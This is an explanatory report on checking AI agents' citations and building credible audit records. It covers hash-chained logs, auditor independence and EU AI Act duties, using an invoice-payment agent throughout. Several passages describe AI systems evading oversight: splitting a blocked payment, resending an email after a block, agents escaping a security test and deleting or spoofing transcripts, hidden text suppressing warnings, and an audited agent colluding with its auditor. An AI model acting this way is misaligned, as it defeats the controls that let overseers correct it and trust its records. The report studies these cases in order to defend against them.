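| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Claims with a link / all claims = 36/40 | 90% |
| Link accuracy | Links that hold / all links = 30/36 | 83% |
| Supported claims | Claims with a link that holds / all claims = 30/40 | 75% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% coverage for this report, even though a quarter of its claims lack support. The result also depends on how the scorer treats partial support. If four of the 30 links that passed supported only part of their claims, a stricter scorer would count 65% of the claims as supported instead of 75%.

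Supported claims in the table correspond to what researchers call "citation recall", the fraction of claims that their cited sources support. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes citation recall as the standard measure of citation quality and cites 2023 work by Gao and colleagues for it.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) measures accuracy per citation. Let *C*ᵢⱼ be 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*, and let *S*ᵢⱼ be 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*. Otherwise each is 0. Then

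citation accuracy = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*S*ᵢⱼ / Σ *C*ᵢⱼ

citation thoroughness = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*S*ᵢⱼ / Σ *S*ᵢⱼ.

In the paper's example, four of seven citations are accurate, so accuracy is 57%. There are ten pairings in which a source supports a statement, and four of them are cited, so thoroughness is 40%. Thoroughness matters less to the manufacturer, because one good source is usually enough for a claim. Accuracy per citation can also be misleading, since a claim with three bad links counts three times.

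### How often research assistants' citations hold

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research reports written by 14 language models. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether the page supported the facts cited to it (factual accuracy). The models consistently linked to working, relevant pages, but every provider's models scored lowest on factual accuracy. More searching reduced factual accuracy, while the other two measures stayed stable.

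A reviewer who checks a link by opening it and glancing at the page tests only the two things that the models already do well. The result also suggests that telling an agent to consult more documents will not necessarily improve its citations.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* examined where errors arise in three open-source research systems, including Nvidia's AI-Q. In each, several agents pass their findings to an orchestrator agent that coordinates them. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem shifted from invented content in the lower-level agents to citation errors by the orchestrator. The system with a smaller model invented content at every stage. A company that checks links only when an agent first creates them could therefore miss the errors that stronger systems tend to make.

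Published accuracy rates vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from two other evaluations. In one, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, which used 100 tasks from real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The two evaluations measured different things, so their scores are a poor basis for comparing systems across them. According to the paper, existing tests of citation support also do not check whether the cited web addresses exist.

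Searching real documents before answering does not solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that work this way hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Current models may do better than those tested. None of the tests involved supplier contracts, so the manufacturer would have to test its own agent.

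### Whether links make people check

A link makes a claim easier to check, but it can also make the claim look already checked. In the experiments described earlier, people who saw more evidence stopped more unsafe requests, but those who missed an error were more confident when they had a better display. Neither result comes from comparing the same claims with and without citations.

The Deloitte and CPS reviewers accepted false citations that a search would have exposed. The citations' standard format may have reassured them, but they may also have been short of time. Nobody knows how carefully they would have read the text if it had no references.

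The manufacturer could run its own test by giving clerks 40 messages from the agent, with links in a random half and four false claims planted in each half (illustrative figures). It would record how many false claims the clerks caught and how often they opened a source. If links made clerks more confident but few opened them, the manufacturer could require clerks to highlight the supporting words in the source before accepting a claim. A test this small would reveal only a large difference, so the manufacturer would need to repeat it with new messages.

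### What each kind of check can detect

| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up the source | A source that does not exist | A real source that does not support the claim |
| Exact quotation matching | Invented or altered quotations and numbers | A faulty paraphrase, or a true quotation that misleads without its context |
| Automated support checker | Many irrelevant or contradictory passages, including paraphrased ones | An exception outside the passage it receives, or an error it shares with the agent |
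| Human reading | Partial support, missing conditions and misuse of an argument | Faults the reader overlooks or lacks the knowledge to recognise |

The Deloitte report shows why a company needs more than one of these checks. Quotation matching would have exposed the invented words attributed to the judge. Looking up the case number would have found a real case, and only comparing the names would have shown that it was the wrong one.

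Hicks describes a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million citations in a database of court records. It can show that a case exists, but someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the point. A missing match is a warning but doesn't prove that a case is fake, because a real case may be absent from the database.

None of the four checks reliably detects an outdated source. Lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision. The manufacturer's register of source versions and expiry dates serves the same purpose. A source that the agent attached after writing the claim can also pass all four checks. Detecting this requires the altered-contract test or a record that the agent opened the source only after it wrote the claim.

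Human reading is the best check for partial support, but careful readers can still disagree. Deloitte and the journalist drew different conclusions from Carney's article. When readers disagree about a contract, the clerk should refer the claim to the lawyer who accepted the contract as a source.

### How many links to check

Software can look up every source and match every quotation cheaply, so sampling only makes sense for human reading. In the report with 36 links, suppose a reviewer reads ten at random. The chance of meeting none of the six bad ones is

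C(30, 10) / C(36, 10) ≈ 12%,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The table gives the same chance for other cases.

| Links read | One bad link among 36 | Two bad links | Six bad links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 12% |
| 18 | 50% | 24% | 1% |
| 30 | 17% | 2% | Almost 0% |

Sampling will usually reveal that a report has many bad links, but it can easily miss a single one. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every bad link. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the chance of reading ten links and finding nothing wrong rises from 12% to about 40%. The four claims without links need to be checked separately, because a sample of links cannot include them.

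The number of links a person reads should depend on how much harm a false claim could do. The approval threshold given earlier, *r* / (*p* × *d*), can be used here too, so that a person reads every link when the potential harm exceeds it. In this case, *p* is the chance that a claim is false, *d* is the share of false claims that reading catches, and *r* is the cost of reading one link.

One link in six fails in the example, but a failed link does not always mean a false claim, as the *Pilecki* citations showed. If a fifth of the failed links are attached to false claims, *p* is about 3.3%. With a reading cost of €3 and a catch rate of 80%, the threshold is about €110. For invoice matches, where a program has already compared the figures, *p* might be only 0.1%, which would raise the threshold to €3,750. All these numbers are illustrative.

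| Harm if the claim is false | Links a person reads |
| --- | --- |
| An irreversible loss, or an effect on someone's legal rights | All, whatever the formula gives |
| A recoverable loss above the threshold | All |
| A recoverable loss below the threshold | A random sample |
| No meaningful loss, as with a rough draft that someone will rewrite | None |

The sample size depends on how many bad links the company can tolerate. In a large batch, reading 59 random links gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad link if 5% are bad. If only 1% are bad, the same chance requires reading 299. When a sampled link fails, the reviewer should read all the links of that kind in the batch, because the errors may share a cause.

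## What audit records contain and what makes them credible

In November 2027 an auditor asks why the manufacturer paid more than the contract price on a March invoice. An evidence link shows which order line the agent compared with the invoice. The auditor also needs to know who approved the payment, which rules applied at the time and whether anyone has edited the log since.

### Nine artifacts and the questions they answer

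| Artifact | Question it answers | Contents for the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register of agents and owners | Which agents are running, and who is accountable for each? | Its identity, model version, tools and owner |
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, and how badly? | The amount at risk and the reversibility of each kind of action |
| Permitted-level decision | Who allowed this, on what evidence and until when? | The level, its limits, the treasurer's signature and the review date |
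| Approval record | Who approved this exact action, and what did they look at? | The clerk's name, the hash of the request, the documents opened and the time |
| Run log | What did the agent read, request and do? | Every tool call with its details and result, including blocked calls |
| Evidence links | What supported each claim or action? | The invoice line and order line, with their versions |
| Overrides and incidents | When did people step in, and what went wrong? | Rejected matches, stopped payments and their causes |
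| Change history | What was different at the time? | Earlier versions of the model, prompt, rules and source documents |
| Results of control tests | Did the controls work? | The clerks' catch rate and the time taken by the last rehearsed stop |

These artifacts have to share identifiers, such as the invoice number and the hash of the approval request. Otherwise the auditor has nine separate files and has to guess which approval belongs to which payment.

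*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework published in July, lists 12 artifacts for deciding whether a company should deploy an agent. Most describe the agent's set-up, such as its purpose, tools, approved sources and who may authorise what. Others contain test scenarios, scores and the deployment decision. Only a receipt and a replay package record individual actions, and none of the artifacts keeps a history of overrides, incidents or changes. The list is therefore better suited to approving an agent than to investigating one afterwards. Its record of what the agent may remember is worth borrowing, because an invoice agent that remembers an old surcharge might accept a new one too easily.

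In Sure's main example, someone asks a finance agent to pay a vendor $75,000, and company policy requires extra approval for payments above $50,000. The system prepares the payment, holds it and writes a receipt. The receipt contains the requester's identity and role, the policy version, the condition that failed, a hash of the request, the decision and the time. After an approver signs off, the system checks the same request again. The outcome changes from held to admitted, and the receipt links the two decisions.

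A log of only completed payments would leave out blocked attempts, which can matter. Suppose the policy engine blocks a payment of €1,250 and the invoice agent then pays the supplier €625 twice. Without a record of the blocked call, the auditor sees two ordinary small payments. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier version. Only the record of the earlier attempt shows that the second email might have been a way around the rule.

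Sure also distinguishes evidence of compliance from evidence of control. A log reviewed in November can show that a March payment lacked approval, but by then the money is gone. A receipt is evidence of control only if the system wrote it before the payment could take effect and could have held the payment. A replay should also use the stored request, because running the language model again might generate a different one, and the replay would then test a request that was never made.

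*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a "workflow record" that covers the work around the agent. It documents the process before the change and its objective, the agent's tasks and authority, the points where people review or override it, the fallback procedures and any significant errors. It also records the effects on people's skills, learning, progression and satisfaction, and the total effort, including the time they spend checking and repairing the agent's work.

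The effort figure can change a company's opinion of an agent. For example, the invoice agent might save clerks 300 hours a month while they spend 120 hours repairing its bad matches (illustrative figures). The agent's own log would not include the repair work. Wu and colleagues report that 70.7% of Singapore firms using AI said it had improved productivity, but note that existing statistics don't capture the full cost of checking and rework. The information on skills helps an auditor judge how far to rely on an approval.

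Neither proposal includes results from a company that used it. Sure's cases are invented scenarios, and the workflow record came from a workshop.

### Reconstructing one disputed payment

The disputed invoice is for 400 brackets at €21.50 each. The contract price is €20, so the manufacturer paid €600 more than the auditor expected. All details are illustrative.

| Record | What it contains | Who writes it | What an outsider could not tell without it |
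| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order history | 2 March: a named buyer changes the price in order 7731 from €20 to €21.50 and enters "steel surcharge" as the reason | Purchasing system | That the price changed before the invoice arrived |
| Run log | 9 March, 08:31: the agent reads invoice 20317 and version 2 of the order, with the hashes of both | Software that runs the agent | Which version the agent used |
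| Evidence link | The quantity and price on the invoice match line 1 of the order | Number-matching program | What the program compared |
| Rule decision | €8,600 is above the €1,200 limit, so version 3 of the payment rules holds the payment for one clerk | Policy engine | Which rule applied |
| Approval record | 10:05: a named clerk approves €8,600 to the account ending 2206, after 14 seconds, having opened the invoice but not the order | Approval service | Who approved the payment and what they opened |
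| Bank statement | 10 March: €8,600 leaves for the account ending 2206 | Bank | Whether the bank paid what the clerk approved |

*AS 1215*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, suggests a test for these records. It requires auditors' working papers to be clear enough for an experienced auditor "having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions, and to find out who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The standard doesn't cover a company's own payment records, but an outsider investigating the invoice needs much the same information.

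Nian and colleagues break the task into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. For the payment itself, the outsider can answer the first four from the six records. The bank paid €8,600 after the agent matched the invoice to a recently changed order. A payment of that size needed one clerk's approval, and a clerk approved it. The outsider can name both that clerk and the buyer who changed the price.

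The records don't settle the dispute, however. The contract allows a surcharge only if the supplier requests it in writing, and no record links the buyer's change to such a request. The buyer may remember a letter, but the PCAOB doesn't accept an oral explanation alone when auditors have to fill gaps in their own documentation, and the same caution seems sensible here.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim "undecidable" when the records neither support nor contradict it, in which case the auditor should name the missing record. Here, the records support the claim that the payment followed the payment rules. The claim that €21.50 was an agreed price is undecidable until someone finds the supplier's letter. Reporting a violation would be premature, because the letter may exist outside the record.

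The missing evidence concerns a decision a person made a week before the agent read anything. A company that kept detailed logs of its AI but only ordinary notes of everything else would fail this audit at the same point. A required field for the supplier's letter in the purchasing system would help. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that omitting one required field from a log's format can make a whole class of policies impossible to check, however many events the log contains.

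Zhao would have the auditor and the company settle the exact claim before examining any records. "A person approves every large payment" is too vague to check. A checkable claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records used and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the manufacturer, the claim might be that every payment above €1,200 in March 2027 had a clerk's approval for that amount and account, under version 3 of the payment rules, according to the bank statement and the approval service's log.

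### Protecting records against later changes

The auditor's fifth question was whether the evidence could be trusted. A buyer who had invented the surcharge might want to alter the order history in October, and an administrator might want to hide a payment that skipped approval.

Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not let ordinary users overwrite or delete old ones, so they make corrections by adding entries. PCAOB rules similarly let auditors add to a completed audit file if they record the date, the preparer's name and the reason, but do not let them delete anything from it.

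Chained hashes expose changes made by someone who gets around that restriction. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row of the log has a sequence number *n* and a hash

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, contentₙ),

where H is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous row. If someone changes the amount in row 500, its stored hash no longer fits. If they recompute that hash, row 501 no longer fits, and so on to the end of the log. A checking program goes through the rows and reports the first break.

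An administrator with full access can still recompute every row and produce a valid chain. *aiAuthZ* notes that only an outside copy of the latest hash exposes such a rewrite. If the manufacturer sends that hash to its audit firm every night, in November the firm can recompute the chain up to 9 March and compare the result with the hash it received that night.

The outside witness does not need to hold the records. *Right to History* (2026) cites a log design in which 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 KB. Such designs combine hashes in pairs until one remains, so doubling the number of events adds only one step to the proof for any event.

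Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, uses a blockchain as the outside witness but accepts that a trusted timestamp service or a public log could also serve. For one manufacturer, an email to the audit firm is probably enough. Brömme specifies that the witness proves a record existed in this exact form by a given time. It does not prove when the event happened or that the record is true.

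| Protection | What it prevents or exposes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Append-only storage | Ordinary users overwriting or deleting entries | Changes by whoever controls the storage |
| Chained hashes | Later edits, deletions and reordering | A rewrite of the whole chain |
| Digital signature | Entries forged by someone without the signing key | False entries by the key holder |
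| Outside witness | A rewrite of anything the witness's hash covers | Changes made before the witness received the hash |

AI agents may also tamper with records. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into OpenAI agents that escaped the controls of an internal security test in 2026 and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts. An invoice agent should therefore have no write access to the approval log and no access to the witness.

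None of these protections proves that the clerk thought about the invoice. The approval record can be intact, signed and witnessed and still show only a click after 14 seconds. The short time on screen and the unopened order are grounds for suspicion, but even a clerk who opens every document and looks at it for two minutes may not be thinking about it. Zhao therefore lists the approver's understanding as something that cannot be established even when every record is present. Requiring a written reason would help slightly, until clerks started pasting the same sentence. Planted test cases provide better evidence of attention, but only for clerks in general, not for this payment.

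### Why an intact log can still be false

The protections above apply only after an entry is recorded, so they do not guard against entries that are false when written or never recorded at all. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines chained hashes with a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

A hash chain can verify records that are false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software around a coding agent write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The software's own hash chain verified all 28 records. Such records could reach the top level of the scale that Nian and colleagues use for the integrity of evidence (none, append-only, hash-chained, signed).

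Records also lose content when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that Dai and colleagues ran unmodified, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. If the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving a record that looked complete.

Careful reading is a weak defence against altered records. Dai and colleagues made copies of 115 records, changed each copy in one place, and mixed the copies with the originals. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

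A second record, written by something the agent's software does not control, worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between the software and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. An ordinary program then compared the two records. Entries missing from the agent's record pointed to omissions, and entries found only there pointed to inventions or changes. With all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tests covered only coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

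The bank statement already provides a second record of the invoice agent's payments. A program can compare it with the run log to find payments that appear in only one of them. For other actions, the mail server can record messages and the purchasing system can record which order versions the agent opened. Each system should keep its record on its own side. When Dai and colleagues built software that gave false information to both the model and the log, the record of model traffic contained the same false information, and only the log of the programs that ran exposed it.

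Zhao proves that a signed log alone can't support a claim such as "every large payment had approval". An agent that makes only approved payments in March could leave the same log as one that also makes a large payment without approval and doesn't log it. An auditor who sees only the log has to give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second.

Disproving the claim is easier, because one large payment on the bank statement with no matching approval is enough, provided the approval log is complete for that period. If the company has lost that log, an auditor can't tell whether the payment was approved, and the loss is a separate finding. An approval click in the agent's own chat window doesn't replace the missing log, because the agent's software wrote the only record of the click.

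### Grading the independence of an audit

The auditor may also depend on the company or use the same AI as the agent under audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) presents a scheme that grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales.

| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators review their own work | A second team in the same reporting line | A separate organisation that the company pays | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
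| Which AI components they share | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | A different model version, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | At most a cloud provider; model family, vendor and tools differ | No AI model and no route to the data |
| Who could alter the evidence unnoticed | The agent | The operator or provider of the logs | A provider that fabricates records before sealing them | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

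An auditor's overall grade is the lowest of the individual grades. A regulator's auditor who runs the company's own model on the agent's own account of its work gets 0, even though that auditor is fully independent in the usual sense. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an adversary needs only one weak point, because a captured auditor will sign anything, a shared model misses what the agent missed, and altered evidence supports any story. If a company won't disclose its AI components, the second grade can't exceed 1.

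A worked example applies the scheme to an agent that matches invoices with orders and goods receipts. It considers four faults: hidden text in a supplier's note suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice carries altered payee details, an operator rewrites the log of exceptions, and the audited agent secretly coordinates with an auditing agent. In a conventional internal audit, a second team runs another agent from the same model family on the provider's logs. This audit's three grades are 1, 0 and 1, so its overall grade is 0.

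Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal team using an AI reviewer to audit an agent would find and report only 5.9% of the faults the audit could in principle detect. The figure comes from assumed values, not from a real audit. They assume that the reviewer misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses come from causes it shares with the agent, so it catches 9.9% of what the agent missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what it catches, which gives 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%). Other plausible values for the share of misses with shared causes and for the reporting rate give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

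The 5.9% applies only to the hidden text and the duplicate invoice. The audit can't detect the other two faults at any values, because detecting them in the model requires tamper-evident records. The model also leaves out the human auditors' own testing, and a team that pulled 50 invoices and matched them by hand could do far better.

The scheme is more useful for comparing ways to spend money. An outside firm that uses the agent's model family detects 8.9% of cases of the fault it is worst at finding. For an internal team with different AI, an ordinary matching program and well-protected records, the equivalent figure is 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less favourable assumption about that AI. These figures rest on assumptions too, but they give reason to suspect that hiring an outside firm achieves little if it uses the same model family.

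Counting only the lowest grade can misrank audits. The internal team gets 1 overall, while an audit graded 2 on every scale gets 2 but detects less, at 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and require auditors to publish all three grades. They treat their suggested minimum grades for high-risk systems as placeholders until someone has tested the scheme with planted faults.

The auditor can check invoice matches with an ordinary program instead of a model, but the program should read the orders directly from the purchasing system. If it used the agent's connection and that connection cut off long orders, the program would miss the same lines as the agent.

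### When ten reviewers count as two

A company might hope to make up for a shared model by running more copies of it. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling to show how little this adds. If *n* reviewers' misses have a correlation of *r* with one another, the effective number of independent reviewers is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten reviewers count as ten when *r* = 0, where they miss different things, and as one when *r* = 1, where they all miss the same things. At *r* = 0.5 they count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, and a thousand reviewers would count as just under two.

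*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The judges came from seven model families, so buying from several vendors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

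The formula describes how much information the reviewers' average opinion carries, but an auditor often needs to know the chance that at least one reviewer notices a fault. The correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine that chance. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two models in which each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation is about 0.44. In one model, 4.6% of faults get past all nine reviewers, and in the other only 0.9% do. Which model is more accurate depends on whether some faults get past every reviewer of that kind, as a hidden instruction that works on a whole model family might.

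The formula also applies to people, which is another reason for the two people checking a change of bank details to use different evidence.

### Stating what a record covers

An audit record can cover less than its readers assume, even when the auditor is independent and the evidence cannot be altered. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with measurements from a company that monitors public web pages. Between two visits, the content of 298 pages changed, but 294 of them had the same number of bytes. A monitor that recorded only the length would have reported no change on those 294 pages. Its length records would have been accurate, but even if signed, they would not have shown that the content had changed.

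The company also found 74 readings that had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of its own tool. A hash of such a reading is valid only for the part the tool read.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to carry a separate statement of its coverage, including whether the observation finished, which population the record came from, and what the auditor left out and why. They keep this apart from the grades because a record's completeness doesn't determine how hard it is to alter. Without such a statement, a record supports conclusions only about the part that was observed.

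The manufacturer's weekly check of matches might carry this statement (illustrative figures):

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Finished? | Yes, all 50 matches |
| Population | 2,310 matches from 8 to 14 March 2027 |
| Left out | 140 invoices in foreign currencies, because the clerk had no exchange rates |
| Compared | Quantity, unit price and total, against the order but not the contract |

The last row adds a field to the three that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose, and it would have helped with the disputed invoice. The brackets could have passed this check, and the auditor might have taken a report of "50 matches checked, no errors" to mean that someone had compared the price with the contract.

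### The costs of keeping records

#### Watching the staff

A company whose approval records show how long each payment request stayed on screen and which documents the clerk opened is also monitoring its clerks all day. This may make the data worse, because clerks who know that managers rank them by minutes on screen will leave requests open while they do something else.

Access rules can limit the harm, for example by showing managers only team totals and making names available only to an auditor or during an investigation. Planted test cases also reduce the need for monitoring. The workflow record's information on skills and satisfaction should come from surveys and stay out of the payment logs, or staff will probably not answer honestly.

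#### Personal data

Run logs collect names, addresses, bank details and whatever else a supplier writes in an email. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that protecting evidence better tends to mean keeping more records for longer. A chain of records that nobody can edit also seems to conflict with a duty to erase someone's data.

*aiAuthZ* avoids much of that conflict. It stores the sensitive content of each row in encrypted form and calculates the chain from a hash of the content. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content, keeps the row and adds an entry recording the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that a decision took place and how it turned out. The system should also delete any secret value it mixed into the hash of an account number, so that nobody can work out the number later.

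#### Legal exposure

Good records also preserve evidence against the company that keeps them. If the manufacturer pays a fraudster, the supplier's lawyers will want the record showing that the approval took 14 seconds, so some managers will conclude that recording less is safer.

That is probably a mistake for payments, because the manufacturer needs the same records to defend itself. To recover the €600, it would have to show that the supplier never requested a surcharge, which it can do only if its file of letters is complete. Deleting records once a dispute has begun looks worse than never having kept them. The manufacturer should set deletion dates in advance, respecting the legal minimum retention period, and suspend deletion when a dispute starts.

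#### Storage and reading time

Storage is the smallest of these burdens. If each invoice takes ten tool calls and each call produces 20 KB of records, a month's log is 2 GB (illustrative figures). Dai and colleagues kept a second record that was 2.78 times the size of the first. At that ratio, a second record would add less than 6 GB. Recording also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that a check before each tool call, including a signed and chained record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

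Reading the records takes far more time. A person who spent five seconds on each of the 100,000 tool calls would need about 139 hours a month. Brömme argues that recording everything creates noise and exposes private data, and recommends recording by risk instead. Records of approvals, data transfers and permission changes would be protected individually, and records of routine activity would be protected in periodic batches.

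Nobody knows in advance which entry will matter. In the disputed payment, an important entry recorded a routine step, the agent reading an order. The manufacturer can keep such entries small by storing only the document's number, version and hash, and can protect a whole day's entries by sending one hash of them to the audit firm. Software can compare the log with the bank's records every night and pass only the differences to a person.

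The manufacturer could give an outsider one page per payment, like the table of six records above. An ordinary program should assemble the page by copying the fields. If a language model summarized the records instead, it might omit that the clerk never opened the order, and the auditor would have one more AI claim to check.

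## What laws, regulators and auditors require

No single law requires all nine of the manufacturer's audit artifacts, and the EU's AI Act probably requires none of them for an invoice agent. Older rules on accounts and signatures matter more here and apply whether a clerk or an agent handles the payment.

These texts are not equally binding. A company has to obey a law or regulation. It may depart from a regulator's guidance, such as Singapore's framework, although an inspector will probably ask why. A technical standard binds a company only if a law or a contract refers to it.

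### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for systems it calls high-risk, and places light duties or none on most others. It also covers companies outside the EU if people use their AI's output in the EU. The first high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

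| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to industrial machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer's factory robots and hiring software may therefore fall under separate sets of rules.

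A system already on the market or in use before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. According to the law firm Cooley, the exemption covers a type and model of system, so a provider can keep selling new units if the design stays materially the same. The exemption may not last long for an agent, because vendors often replace the language model inside it and the amended articles do not specify whether that counts as a significant design change.

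### Who owes which duty

The Act divides most duties between a system's provider and its deployer. A company that builds an agent under its own name for its own staff is both.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains the most important duties on logs and oversight. These duties apply only to high-risk systems.

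| Article | Who owes it | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

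#### Logs

Article 12 requires logs to capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and these include the people who verified each match. For other systems, Article 12 does not require a record of who approved an action.

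The logging requirement also does not mention chained hashes or an outside witness. A log that an administrator could rewrite might therefore satisfy its wording, although Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

Six months is the minimum. Both articles require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different one. Six months would be too short for payments. The agent read the disputed bracket invoice on 9 March 2027, so a company that deleted logs after six months would have lost that entry by 10 September, two months before the auditor asked about it. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market.

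The phrase "under their control" also leaves a gap. If a vendor hosts the agent and keeps all its logs, the deployer may have nothing to retain, and the vendor could delete everything after six months. A deployer that expects to need the logs should use the contract to secure its own copy. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

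#### Oversight

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the system's design to let the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider either builds in the necessary measures or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out.

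These duties are proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article doesn't set a catch rate, a limit on requests per reviewer or a minimum time per decision. It requires two people only for remote biometric identification, where both must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border work may be exempt.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. If using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

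A clerk who is allowed to reject payments has less authority in practice than the job description suggests if they must justify every rejection to a manager with a month-end target.

### Whether the invoice agent is high-risk

Most office uses of AI fall outside the high-risk class. Drafting letters, summarising meetings and matching invoices are not among the listed uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, describe the class as limited to systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

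A system can enter the class through a regulated product or through the list in Annex III. The invoice agent is not a safety component of any product, but two entries on the list come close to its work. In the text on SpringLex, an online edition of the Act, one entry covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (individuals, not companies), except systems used to detect financial fraud. The other covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

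Matching a company's invoices and paying them is neither of these, so the agent as described is very probably not high-risk. Four changes could alter that:

- **Credit checks on individuals.** Some suppliers are sole traders. If the manufacturer had the agent judge whether a self-employed carpenter was creditworthy enough for an advance payment, it would be evaluating an individual. Checking the same carpenter's invoice for fraud would fall within the exception.
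- **Scoring the clerks.** The approval log stores how long each clerk looked at a request. An AI system that used those times to rate clerks' attention would be monitoring and evaluating workers.
- **A vague brochure.** Under the draft guidelines, if a vendor presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. A single exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes those uses.
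- **A new job for the agent.** If the manufacturer took an agent sold for invoices and used it to rank job applicants, Article 25 would make the manufacturer the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties.

The second change is the most likely to surprise a careful company, because the invoice agent could remain outside the class while a tool bought to audit its reviewers fell inside it. An ordinary program that adds up review times is probably not an AI system under the Act, which covers systems that infer how to generate outputs from their input. The Act also lets member states protect workers more strongly, so a company should check national employment law before collecting review times.

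A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a company adds a clerk's approval. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty for such systems. The guidelines also assess complex and agentic systems as a whole, so a company could not avoid the high-risk label by splitting a hiring agent into one component that reads applications and another that ranks them.

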